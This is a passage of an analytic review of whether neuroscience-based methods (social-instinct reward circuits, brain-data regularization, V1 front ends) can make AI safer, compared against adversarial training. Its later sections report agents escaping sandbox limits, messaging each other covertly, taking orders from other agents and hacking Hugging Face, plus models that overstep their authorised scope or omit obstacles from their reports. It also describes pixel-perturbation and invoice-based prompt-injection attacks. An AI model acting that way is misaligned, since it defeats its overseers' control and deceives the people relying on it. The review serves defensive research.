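Reverse-engineering a social drive is harder than reverse-engineering hunger. A brainstem circuit can detect low blood sugar, but it doesn't represent concepts like friend, insult or promise. People learn those concepts, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will store them. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He first addressed it in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), which gave examples of the kind of algorithm to look for without claiming they were accurate.

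His more detailed answer, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), starts with simple innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of another person. These switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of someone". Small learned predictors then extend the signal to cases where the person is absent, just as someone who has learned about spiders can feel nervous when told there is one behind them.

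The next step is to detect what the other person feels. Byrnes proposes that while the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be about the other person. A predictor that learned from a person's own pleasure and pain then responds to someone else's, and the Steering Subsystem can use its output without modeling the other person's life.

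Byrnes draws the resulting "compassion / spite circuit" as a diagram, but its basic logic fits in a line:

$$v = a \times f \times p$$

Here $p$ is how pleased the other person seems, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, $a$ is how much the encounter seems to matter, and $v$ is how good or bad it feels. Suppose an important person is in pain, with $p = -0.5$ and $a = 2$. If that person is a friend ($f = 1$), $v$ is −1 and seeing the pain is distressing. If the person is an enemy ($f = -1$), $v$ is +1 and seeing the same pain is enjoyable.

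Byrnes argues that this circuit also makes people want admiration. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact with you or comes over to talk, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. Your brain therefore learns to want other people to feel pleasure when they think about you in particular. In follow-up posts from November 2025, he calls the two drives Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and connects them with dehumanisation and status-seeking as well as compassion.

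If the hypothesis is correct, compassion would be hard to install by itself, because the same circuit also produces spite when the variable $f$ changes sign, and a desire for approval when it fires mostly in face-to-face encounters. An AI system that craved approval might flatter its users. Engineers could perhaps fix $f$ at a positive value, but a system that took pleasure in everyone's pleasure would also be pleased when a fraudster succeeded.

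The evidence is still thin. The May 2026 version of the paper still has "a sketch" in its title, and Byrnes writes that his confidence falls as the article goes on, with the specific social instincts the most speculative part. He cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints only when they felt friendly toward them, but notes that the rats may simply have found another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. Researchers could test the theory directly by finding the neurons that detect another animal, tracing where their signals go, and looking there for the "thinking of someone" signal. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would make that search much easier.

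### Mammalian values as a starting point

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes a broader and less mechanistic version of the same idea. It suggests that human values consist of values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian part comes from seven emotional systems described by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each can be roughly located in the older parts of the brain. Care, for example, involves part of the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin.

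They offer this list as a starting assumption for inverse reinforcement learning. Their example is a household robot that learns the family pet is nutritious but does not realise that the family loves it. Suppose the robot considers two explanations for the dog's presence, companionship and food, and sees the family feed it. People fattening the dog would also feed it, so each feeding might raise the odds of companionship by a factor of only 1.5. Starting from even odds, the robot would need 12 such observations to reach odds of 99 to 1. If it started with odds of 20 to 1 for companionship, on the assumption that mammals living together care for each other, it would need only four and so have fewer opportunities to harm the dog by mistake.

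But a mistaken assumption adds as many observations as a correct one removes. With starting odds of 20 to 1 in the wrong direction, the robot would need 19 observations. Sarma and Hay mention that the distinction between companion and food can be unclear on a farm, and the robot can't infer from a general fact about mammals which animals a particular family eats.

They are also optimistic that conflicts between cultures may be shallower than they look. Two friends who argue over Indian or Italian food may really want spice and noodles, in which case a Thai restaurant would suit both. A capable AI system might find similar solutions to larger disputes by looking at the values behind people's stated positions. That may be true of some disputes, but shared drives can also cause conflict, as when two groups fight over the same land because both want to protect their children.

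Sarma and Hay's proposal leaves open whether the seven systems describe what the AI should assume about people or what should motivate the AI itself, and they write about both. The difference matters because a robot can be careful around people if it knows they feel rage, but giving it a rage system of its own would make it hazardous. Byrnes is clearer on this point, since he wants to put selected drives into the machine's own reward function.

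The neuroscience is disputed too. Sarma and Hay associate emotion with the older parts of the brain and cognition with the neocortex. Byrnes warns against a similar but cruder idea, the "triune brain", in which a mammalian brain grew on top of a reptilian one. The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all the supposed layers. A follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), acknowledges major controversies in these fields and presents the three-part division as only one possible framing. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) restates the division but, like the original paper, does not turn it into a runnable reward function.

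### Would human drives make a machine safe?

Humans have some drives that nobody would want in a machine. Copying an admirable person would not solve this, since even identical twins can live very different lives. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend copying only selected features.

Copying only the good drives works only if they are separable from the bad ones. Byrnes guesses that compassion for friends and jealousy use largely different circuits, which would allow engineers to strengthen compassion and weaken jealousy. But he also says that a sense of fairness might develop from the same reactions as jealousy, in which case removing jealousy would also remove fairness. Selective copying will remain speculative until someone maps the circuits.

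Most people's good behaviour comes partly from living among others of roughly equal strength, under laws and with reputations to protect. A machine with the same drives and far greater abilities might not face those limits, so people's behaviour is also an imperfect guide to whether it would be safe. Mineault and colleagues suggest that AI systems should perhaps have different values from people, so that the two occupy complementary roles instead of competing. But we can't determine from neuroscience what those values should be.

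Human rewards also vary more than the fixed reward functions engineers are used to. Many are homeostatic, meaning they depend on how far the body is from a desired state. In a simple model, the reward for a drink is the reduction in the squared distance from the ideal water level. If the ideal is 10 and a drink adds 2, the reward is 20 for someone at level 4, 4 for someone at level 8, and −4 for someone at level 10. Rewards also change with age and social setting, so a reward function inferred from a group of students may not fit the same people once they are parents.

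One answer is to copy the rule that produces the reward, including its dependence on internal state, instead of a fixed table of values. This requires more data but is possible in principle. Mineault and colleagues count homeostasis as a safety advantage, because a system with homeostatic drives would stop seeking paperclips once it had enough. This would help only partly, because a system with a goal of exactly 100 paperclips could still go to extremes to guard them. Some human rewards also do not level off. The body can store fat, so the reward for food never fully disappears, and the reward for money may work in a similar way.

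Upbringing may also matter, because Byrnes's own account implies that the same drives can lead to different values. In his example, a woman who barely reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact ends up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Someone with the same circuit but a different pattern of reactions becomes more compassionate. An AI system would have no human body or childhood and might think much faster than the people around it, so its experience could differ from any person's far more than two people's experiences differ from each other.

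Byrnes accepts this and concludes that resemblance to people is not enough to show that a system is safe. Researchers would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and no such theory exists yet. Giving the system a carefully designed childhood would help only for a while. In the 2026 update, he compares programmers to parents whose grown children move to a distant city and adopt whatever habits suit them there. A system that keeps learning in the real world will be shaped by that world and by its reward function, and programmers control only the reward function.

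Programmers may also get few chances to correct a reward function. When a reinforcement-learning system misbehaves now, they switch it off, adjust the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it. He therefore wants "reward function design" to become a research field of its own, alongside the work on social instincts. As he describes it, the field has only a handful of ideas, such as curiosity and inverse reinforcement learning.

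The most practically important objection is that today's large language models are not trained the way Byrnes assumes. They get most of their abilities from learning to predict human-written text, and they have no equivalent of a hypothalamus that has been rewarding them since birth. Byrnes does not dispute this, but he argues that such models can often follow instructions sensibly because they learn by imitation, and that this advantage will not carry over to brain-like AGI, which he regards as a different class of algorithm. He expects brain-like AGI to overtake language models because, as of January 2026, these models could not do things like found a company and run it for years without help.

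That forecast could be wrong, and his proposal would then lose much of its urgency. It would still be relevant, because developers also use reinforcement learning to refine language models and must choose what to reward. But they apply that reward late in training, when the model already has detailed concepts of people and their feelings, so the design problem differs from the one the hypothalamus solves. The symbol grounding problem is much less severe when a model can read a description of compassion. Developers would still have to make the model care about compassion, and nobody has shown that a circuit from the human brain would do that better than existing methods.

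## What brain data costs and how it compares with adversarial training

Engineers can already make image classifiers more robust with adversarial training, so brain data is worth collecting only if it adds something to that method or gets the same result more cheaply. Few experiments have tested either possibility. Mineault and colleagues note that most papers compare a network trained with brain data to one with no protection against attacks. They think comparing it to robust networks is more relevant to safety.

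### The missing baseline

The table lists the main vision experiments. It omits digital twins and brain-tuned speech models because nobody appears to have tested them against a comparable attack.

| Method | Network | Attack | Gain over the undefended network | Adversarially trained model included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 similarity penalty | ResNet-18 | PGD, L-infinity | Median perturbation rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034 | Yes, with a median of 0.029 |
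| Monkey V1 co-training | VGG-19 | None, only 14 distortions | 18% in relative accuracy | No attack to compare |
| V1 front end, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | PGD, six weak settings | 34.7 points | Yes, 1.2 points ahead of the front end |
| V1 front end, CIFAR-10 | Three-layer network | PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | Accuracy of 9.5%, no better than guessing | Yes, at 31.5% |
| Monkey IT matching | CORnet-S | PGD, L-infinity 0.001 | 20.9 points | Not stated by Mineault and colleagues |

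We can compare the mouse penalty with the front end on ImageNet by dividing each method's gain by the gain from adversarial training on the same test. The mouse penalty raised the median perturbation by 0.0009 and adversarial training raised it by 0.0265, so the penalty achieved about 3% of adversarial training's gain. The front end gained 34.7 points and adversarial training gained 35.9, so the front end achieved about 97%.

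Much of this difference comes from how the researchers measured robustness. The median perturbation keeps rising as a network withstands larger changes, but the front end's average covers only very small attacks.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss by comparing 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. They were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, all under L-infinity limits. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points.

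The V1 front end lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by only 3.9 points, but this may not be an advantage over adversarial training, because networks that defend against weaker attacks usually lose less accuracy. Bunzel found an average loss of 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 models on the L2 leaderboard, where attacks are weaker, with a limit of 0.5. The adversarially trained network compared with the front end was trained against larger attacks. One trained for the smaller limit might have kept most of its clean accuracy and still matched the front end. To settle this, researchers would need to train several networks at different limits and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy. A brain-based method would be useful if its results were above that curve.

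### How far adversarial training can go

Brain data would also be more valuable if adversarial training were close to its limits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated those limits for CIFAR-10. The researchers, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trained hundreds of networks and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from network size and the amount of training data.

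The networks had between 6 million and 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 itself is far too small for this purpose, so the researchers used image generators to create up to 100 million new pictures per training set. They varied the quality of the pictures too, by changing the generator or the number of steps it took. Each network trained against ten-step PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. For a hypothetical generator whose pictures were statistically indistinguishable from real ones, their main formula is

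$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked pictures, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects $E$. Lower-quality pictures raise $E$ and make each extra picture less useful.

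The fitted exponents imply that the network and the data set should grow at nearly the same rate, so with four times as much computation, it is best to roughly double both. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large and too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues corrected this and, with more computation, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous record of about 71%, and 93.68% on clean pictures.

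The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation anyone uses. Even reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$. Extrapolating by a factor of almost a billion is risky, and a better training method could change the curve, but relying on more computation alone is clearly impractical.

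To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified the altered pictures with an average accuracy of about 64%, 25 points lower than on the originals. If people classified all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

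The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or drawn something that looked like a different object. In 39% of these, most human viewers made the same wrong choice as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

Three colleagues are a very small sample. The comparison also favours humans, since the attack targeted the network's weaknesses rather than people's. Still, it suggests that a perfect copy of human vision could score about 17 points higher on this benchmark than the best network from 2024. Part of the remaining gap to 100% comes from pictures that no longer match their labels.

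### Who leads the benchmark

That 2024 network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. It ranked above a model that scored higher on AutoAttack, for a reason that also matters for brain-inspired defences.

The second-placed model came from *MeanSparse* (2024), which describes how to modify a network after adversarial training by removing small variations in its internal features around their average values. This raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the removal step also interferes with the gradients that attacks use. When an attacker replaced that step with a smoother approximation while calculating gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's accuracy.

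The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. The *MeanSparse* version scored 44.78% on AutoAttack but 42.25% under the stronger attack. That put it behind a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the mouse twins), which led RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking in April 2026 with 42.66%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the first version of *MeanSparse* raised the AutoAttack record only from 59.56% to 59.64%.

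A brain-inspired defence that adds noise or an unusual front end could produce the same kind of false gain, as the noisy networks in the wavelet comparison probably did. Its designers would need to test it against attacks built for it before claiming a place on the leaderboard.

### What one point of robustness is worth

Drawing on the scaling study, Mineault and colleagues estimate that gaining one point of robustness takes about twice the computation. In their simulations, matching a robust teacher added at most one point to adversarial training, so at current accuracy levels the method might replace one doubling of the training computation.

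One doubling takes little compute for the CIFAR-10 record-holder. If $10^{30}$ operations would occupy 25,000 processors for 3,000 years, $10^{21}$ would occupy a single processor for about four weeks at full speed. Real training is less efficient, so the doubling might take one processor several months. Recording from a monkey's cortex requires surgery, trained animals and a specialised laboratory, so it seems unlikely to be cheaper for a single network of this size.

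That point could also be gained at lower cost. Bartoldson and colleagues improved on an earlier leading network by about one point, using the same total computation, just by training a network with less than a third as many weights on more pictures.

Two considerations favour brain data. First, researchers can reuse recordings for any number of networks, whereas they have to pay for the extra computation of adversarial training with each network. Second, each additional point of accuracy requires a larger increase in computation as accuracy rises. Reaching human performance would mean going from $10^{21}$ to $10^{30}$ operations, which is about 30 doublings for a gain of about 17 points. On average, computation would therefore have to grow about 3.4-fold per point instead of doubling.

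Both considerations assume that brain data keeps helping as networks get larger, and the evidence for that is weak. In Pirlot and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain in ordinary accuracy disappeared when they moved from a very small network to ResNet-50. The one-point gain comes from a simulation, and data from a real brain would probably produce a smaller one.

### How much brain data exists

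Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural recordings of all kinds in large public archives and data sets. The largest share of those hours comes from electrodes placed inside the skulls of people with epilepsy, whom hospitals often monitor continuously for a week. These recordings can show how brain activity changes over time, but most were not made to study how people recognise pictures.

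Recordings of single neurons in animals totaled about 3.3 million neuron-hours, where one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour. A microscope that records 8,000 neurons at once, as in the 2019 mouse experiment, would collect that much in a little over 400 hours. More than 94% of the neuron-hours in DANDI, a large archive, came from its ten largest data sets. Most of those ten were from zebrafish and mice, and only one was from macaques, so researchers who want to copy primate vision have much less relevant data than the total.

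The 2024 count is already becoming dated. The *OmniMouse* recordings alone cover more than 2.3 million neurons, which would add roughly 2.3 million neuron-hours if each session lasted about an hour.

To estimate how quickly recording technology improves, Mineault and colleagues used a language model to search 44,000 neuroscience abstracts for large recordings. They checked the results by hand and combined them with earlier databases, for a total of 151 papers. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded at once in studies since 1990. The number doubled every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging. For comparison, they cite estimates that the computation used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months.

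A quantity that doubles every $T$ years grows by a factor of $2^{5/T}$ in five years:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | 5.2 years | 1.9 times |
| Neurons recorded at once with imaging | 1.6 years | 8.7 times |
| Computation used for AI | 6 to 10 months | 64 to 1,024 times |

A small set of recordings could in principle give a very large network a good inductive bias, so brain data can be useful even if it grows more slowly than AI computation. The slow growth matters more for digital twins. If improving a twin's core from 50% to 80% accuracy takes roughly 10,000 times as much data, the amount of data would have to double about 13 times. That would take about 21 years at the growth rate for imaging and 69 years at the rate for electrodes.

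Those figures are too pessimistic for a field that shares its data, because the doubling times describe only how many neurons one experiment can record at once. Laboratories can also run more sessions, record for longer and combine their results. Recording more neurons doesn't guarantee more useful data, because imaging quality varies a lot between microscopes.

### Bits per dollar

Researchers can also learn how people see or think by asking them. Mineault and colleagues therefore argue that anyone planning a large recording project should first show that it would work better than collecting behavioural data. They say brain recordings might do so by capturing information that people can't express, or by providing more information for the same money.

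The second possibility is a test in bits per dollar. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so someone who picks one of 32 equally likely options every second conveys 5 bits a second. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate of 39 bits a second for speech, a rate that is similar across many languages. Another estimate puts the limit for a wide range of visible behaviour at about 10 bits a second. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since speech is itself behaviour, but Mineault and colleagues use the lower one as their benchmark.

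They compared it with the rates at which experimental brain-computer interfaces have decoded people's brain activity:

| Recording method | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Electrodes implanted in the brain | 6.6 to 13.3 |
| fMRI | 3.2 to 7.0 |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.3 |
| EEG, flickering targets | 16.9 |
| Functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves | 0.09 |

The EEG result with flickering targets is high because the person stares at one of several lights, each flashing at its own rate, and the computer identifies which one. This is an efficient way to spell words but reveals little about how someone understands a picture. Among the methods better suited to training AI, only implanted electrodes passed 10 bits a second, in one study of speech. A flexible grid of electrodes on the brain's surface reached 45 bits a second when decoding what an animal saw, but nobody had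 used it in people. The ultrasound result came from a very small volume of the brain, so the method has room to improve.

At these rates, fMRI fails the test even if we don't know its price. An hour of fMRI at 7 bits a second gives about 25,000 bits, while an hour at a keyboard at 10 bits a second gives 36,000. To pass, an hour of scanning would have to cost less than an hour of a volunteer's time at a keyboard, but scanning also requires a volunteer, as well as technicians, a dedicated room and coolant for the magnet.

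But actual labelling tasks yield far less than 10 bits a second. If a volunteer picks the odd one out of three pictures, the answer carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. At one answer every three seconds, that is about 0.5 bits a second, much lower than the best fMRI result. The outcome of the test therefore depends heavily on which task and decoder researchers choose.

The test also treats all bits as equally useful. Decoding rates measure how much of an intended message a computer can recover. Neural regularization uses the fine pattern of responses to each picture, most of which no interface tries to decode. But much of that pattern may be noise or detail specific to one animal. A better measure would be the improvement in robust accuracy per dollar, with brain recordings and behavioural data tested on the same network. The first argument for recordings, that they might contain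 information people can't put into words or clicks, is more convincing.

### Behavioural data as a cheaper rival

Two behavioural methods already aim at some of the same benefits as brain data.

ClickMe is a data set in which people clicked on the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. Mineault and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that trained image classifiers so that activity in their convolutional layers matched maps of these clicks. The networks came to rely less on fragile high-frequency patterns and better resisted attacks with an L2 limit. They also resembled neurons in monkey IT more closely, although their training used no monkey recordings.

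Muttenthaler and colleagues, in work published in *Nature* in 2025, used judgments of similarity. These often come from the odd-one-out task. A common model of the task assumes that people look for the most similar pair and leave out the remaining picture. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$, the probability that a person leaves out picture $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

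Suppose a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 2, the dog and a teapot 1, and the wolf and the teapot 0. The model then predicts that people will pick the teapot as the odd one out about 67% of the time. Researchers can make a network's representation of the pictures more like a person's by adjusting the network until its similarities predict people's choices.

There are too few human answers to train a large model directly. The method that Mineault and colleagues describe first uses the answers to train a teacher model, which produces many human-like judgments about ImageNet pictures. It then fine-tunes other vision models on those judgments. The fine-tuned models matched human judgments more closely, learned new categories from fewer examples, and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Like the small digital twin in the mouse experiment, the teacher turns a limited set of measurements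 into as many training targets as needed.

Volunteers can do both tasks online, so researchers can collect answers from thousands of people without surgery or a scanner. The data is also human, whereas most single-neuron recordings come from mice and monkeys.

These results don't show that behavioural data can replace adversarial training either. Handling unfamiliar pictures is different from resisting a white-box attack, and a gain under an L2 attack is hard to interpret without knowing how large it is and how a robust network performs under the same attack. Behavioural methods should be compared with the same baseline as brain-based ones.

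Mineault and colleagues see human judgments and animal recordings as complementary. The judgments would set the broad organisation of a model's representation, such as keeping animals apart from tools, and the recordings would supply the fine detail of how vision responds to small changes in a picture. This division is reasonable because adversarial robustness depends on small changes, and people can't report most of what their visual system does with them. A simple test would be to train one network on clicks or similarity judgments and another on the same data plus neural recordings. If the second were no more robust, the recordings would not have been worth collecting.

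### Is neuroscience too slow?

Even useful brain data could arrive too late. Mineault and colleagues call this criticism "common and justified" and accept that neuroscience has historically moved far too slowly to affect AI development on relevant timescales. If the most capable systems change substantially within a year or two, a method that needs a decade of recordings may be ready only after the systems it was meant to protect are out of use.

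They reply in part that researchers can now record thousands of neurons at once, map neural circuits in great detail, and run many experiments on computer models instead of animals. Pooling data also helps, since a model core trained on several animals needs little video data from each new animal. But researchers would still have to record responses to adversarial images separately.

University laboratories are better suited to small projects that lead to papers than to building a tool or data set that hundreds of others will use. Mineault and colleagues also suggest using national laboratories, non-profits, ambitious start-ups or focused research organisations, which are temporary teams set up to produce one specific tool or resource. They believe that enough money and coordination could cut the doubling time for electrode recordings from 5.2 years to 2. Two of the roadmap's co-authors have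 an interest in this recommendation because they work at Convergent Research, which launches focused research organisations, and at E11 Bio, which is one.

A two-year doubling time would give about 5.7 times as many neurons after five years, instead of 1.9 times. That would be a major advance for neuroscience, but AI computation would still grow far faster. The roadmap dates from late 2024, and the target for its larger projects is seven years, or about 2031. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast AI progresses, and experts disagree widely about that.

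Mineault and colleagues' last reply is that the money would do some good even if the effect on AI safety were small, which they call a "default good" scenario. Better recording tools could speed up treatments for neurological disease and make neuroscience experiments faster and cheaper. This is a sound reason for a medical charity or a government to pay for the tools. Someone with a fixed budget for AI safety would still have to ask whether the same money would reduce risk more if spent on adversarial training, behavioural data or something unrelated to the brain.

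The objection is most serious for accurate models of human vision or human values, which depend on recordings that don't exist yet. It matters little for the V1 front end, which needs no new recordings, or for experiments with existing data. Researchers could now retrain the mouse and monkey networks alongside adversarially trained ones, test them all at standard attack sizes, and find out within months whether larger recordings are worth waiting for.

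## Whether the results bear on frontier models

Even if a brain-based method did well in those tests, the result would apply only to image classifiers. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are mostly large transformers that read and write text, take in images, and use tools such as a web browser or command line. The main vision experiments used networks like ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have roughly 12 million and 26 million weights, and several used pictures only 32 or 64 pixels wide. Some language experiments used much larger models, with up to 72 billion weights in Xiao and colleagues' work on logic problems, but they measured accuracy rather than safety.

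Agents differ from image classifiers in more than size. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and a person can usually check its answer by looking at the picture. An agent, which takes a series of actions to complete a task, can interpret its input correctly and still do something its user never authorised, a failure that robust accuracy doesn't measure. Mineault and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with future agents, so it is fair to ask whether brain-inspired methods address the failures that agents showed in 2026.

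### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents involved were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. They got around both restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They left each other messages there and tricked the service into sending requests to the internet. They then found exposed Hugging Face login credentials and used previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers.

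OpenAI identifies four patterns behind this behaviour: cheating to obtain reward, persisting on seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. None of these is a failure of perception. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the test's tasks (198 of 898), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Most agents already had the flag. They kept attacking because they had found the test's paper and code online and predicted in their reasoning that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing.

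The agents' written reasoning also counts against a perceptual explanation. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another paused before running unauthorised code, but continued after treating a different agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as authorisation. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part. In these cases the written reasoning included the relevant facts, though such reasoning is an incomplete guide to why a model acts as it does.

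Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The first message between agents dates from May, before that period.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when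 that was unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent on hard tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised steps, which improving a model's vision would not change.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work (quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's safety documentation).

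In the roadmap's terms, these are mostly failures of specification. The roadmap classes two of its eight proposals under specification alone. One, inferring the brain's loss and reward functions, has no working experiment. The other would build safety guardrails into AI systems by training them through stages modelled on evolution. Fine-tuning on brain scans of people making moral judgments, which aims partly at specification, produced a null result. The methods with the most experimental support, neural regularization and V1 front ends, address a kind of error that had no reported role in either case.

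Two cases from one company are a narrow sample, though. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own agents, and OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in internal tests. Attacks with altered pictures may be less likely to become public, because someone who fooled a deployed model that way would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Crafted images

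The best reason to think the vision experiments matter for frontier models is that strangers can give these models altered pictures. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives reading incoming invoices and entering the details into accounting software as an example of a suitable job. Anyone can send a company an invoice, so if the model reads invoices as images, a stranger can choose some of its input pixels.

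A multimodal model usually cuts an image into patches. A vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and the language model processes these alongside the words of the user's request. An attacker with access to the weights can follow the gradient from the model's answer all the way back to the pixels, and look for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log P(y^* \mid x+\delta,\, q)$$

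Here $x$ is the image, $q$ is the user's request and $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants, such as a command to send a file. PGD can do this search too, by taking steps that make $y^*$ more likely instead of steps that raise the model's error.

In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used image perturbations to make multimodal models produce harmful text that their training was meant to prevent. Their attacks on text alone were much less effective. Effective attacks are easier to find with images because an attacker can change each pixel slightly but can only swap whole words.

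Agents add a further risk because their outputs are actions. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2025), Wu, Shah and colleagues built 200 adversarial tasks on realistic test websites. The attacker made imperceptible changes to one picture that took up less than 5% of a page's pixels. This made agents built on commercial models pursue the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases. The highest success rates depended on a separate image-captioning model with public weights. Attacks developed on other vision encoders and then transferred to the commercial model worked less often. The models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current agent would fail.

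Even a low success rate is useful to an attacker who can try again. If one altered invoice in a thousand worked, and each attempt were independent, someone who sent 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra resisted prompt injection well. In this type of attack, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Help Net Security gives no separate result for images, so we can't tell from its report whether the model's vision has become harder to fool.

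An attacker doesn't need to hide anything in the pixels. An invoice could carry a printed instruction to change the supplier's bank details. A model with perfect human-like vision would read the instruction correctly, but could still obey it if the model follows instructions from people it shouldn't. The same weakness let one OpenAI agent accept "GO" from another. A more robust vision encoder would block only attacks hidden in the pixels, so attackers could switch to visible instructions.

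Adversarial training against the hidden kind of attack has already moved from classifiers to multimodal models. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, a vision encoder that many open multimodal models use, and put the new encoder into existing models without retraining the language part. Attacks that had forced the original models to output a chosen sentence almost always failed on the modified models at the perturbation sizes tested.

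The V1, mouse and monkey experiments tested only classifiers, so they don't show whether a brain-like encoder would protect a multimodal model. A useful test would start from an adversarially trained encoder, add a penalty based on monkey or human recordings, and train a second copy with shuffled recordings. Researchers would then attack the complete multimodal models, including with the printed instructions that no encoder should be expected to stop. A university group could do this with open models.

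### What each method would require

A laboratory that wanted to use these methods in a frontier model would face quite different problems with each one.

| Method | Where it would attach | What the laboratory would need | Failure it might reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | Input to the vision encoder | A retrained encoder that can still read small text | Errors caused by altered images |
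| Similarity penalty | Any layer, for images or text | Brain recordings of suitable material, and a comparison with shuffled recordings | Misreading of images or requests |
| Brain-derived reward function | Reinforcement learning | A working model of human social rewards | Harmful or unauthorised actions |

A V1 front end has no counterpart for text, which reaches a language model as tokens rather than as an image. Even for images, a front end that suits photographs may not suit screenshots. At the standard version's assumed field of view, a filter tuned like a typical macaque V1 neuron would have stripes that repeat about every 12 pixels, which is close to the height of a line of small type. The strokes of that type are one or two pixels wide. Some of the filters are finer, but the front end's noise could also obscure detail.

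A classifier can lose that much detail and still recognise a dog, but an agent that loses it might misread a digit in an account number. The laboratory could enlarge each screenshot first, but doubling its width and height gives the encoder four times as many patches to process.

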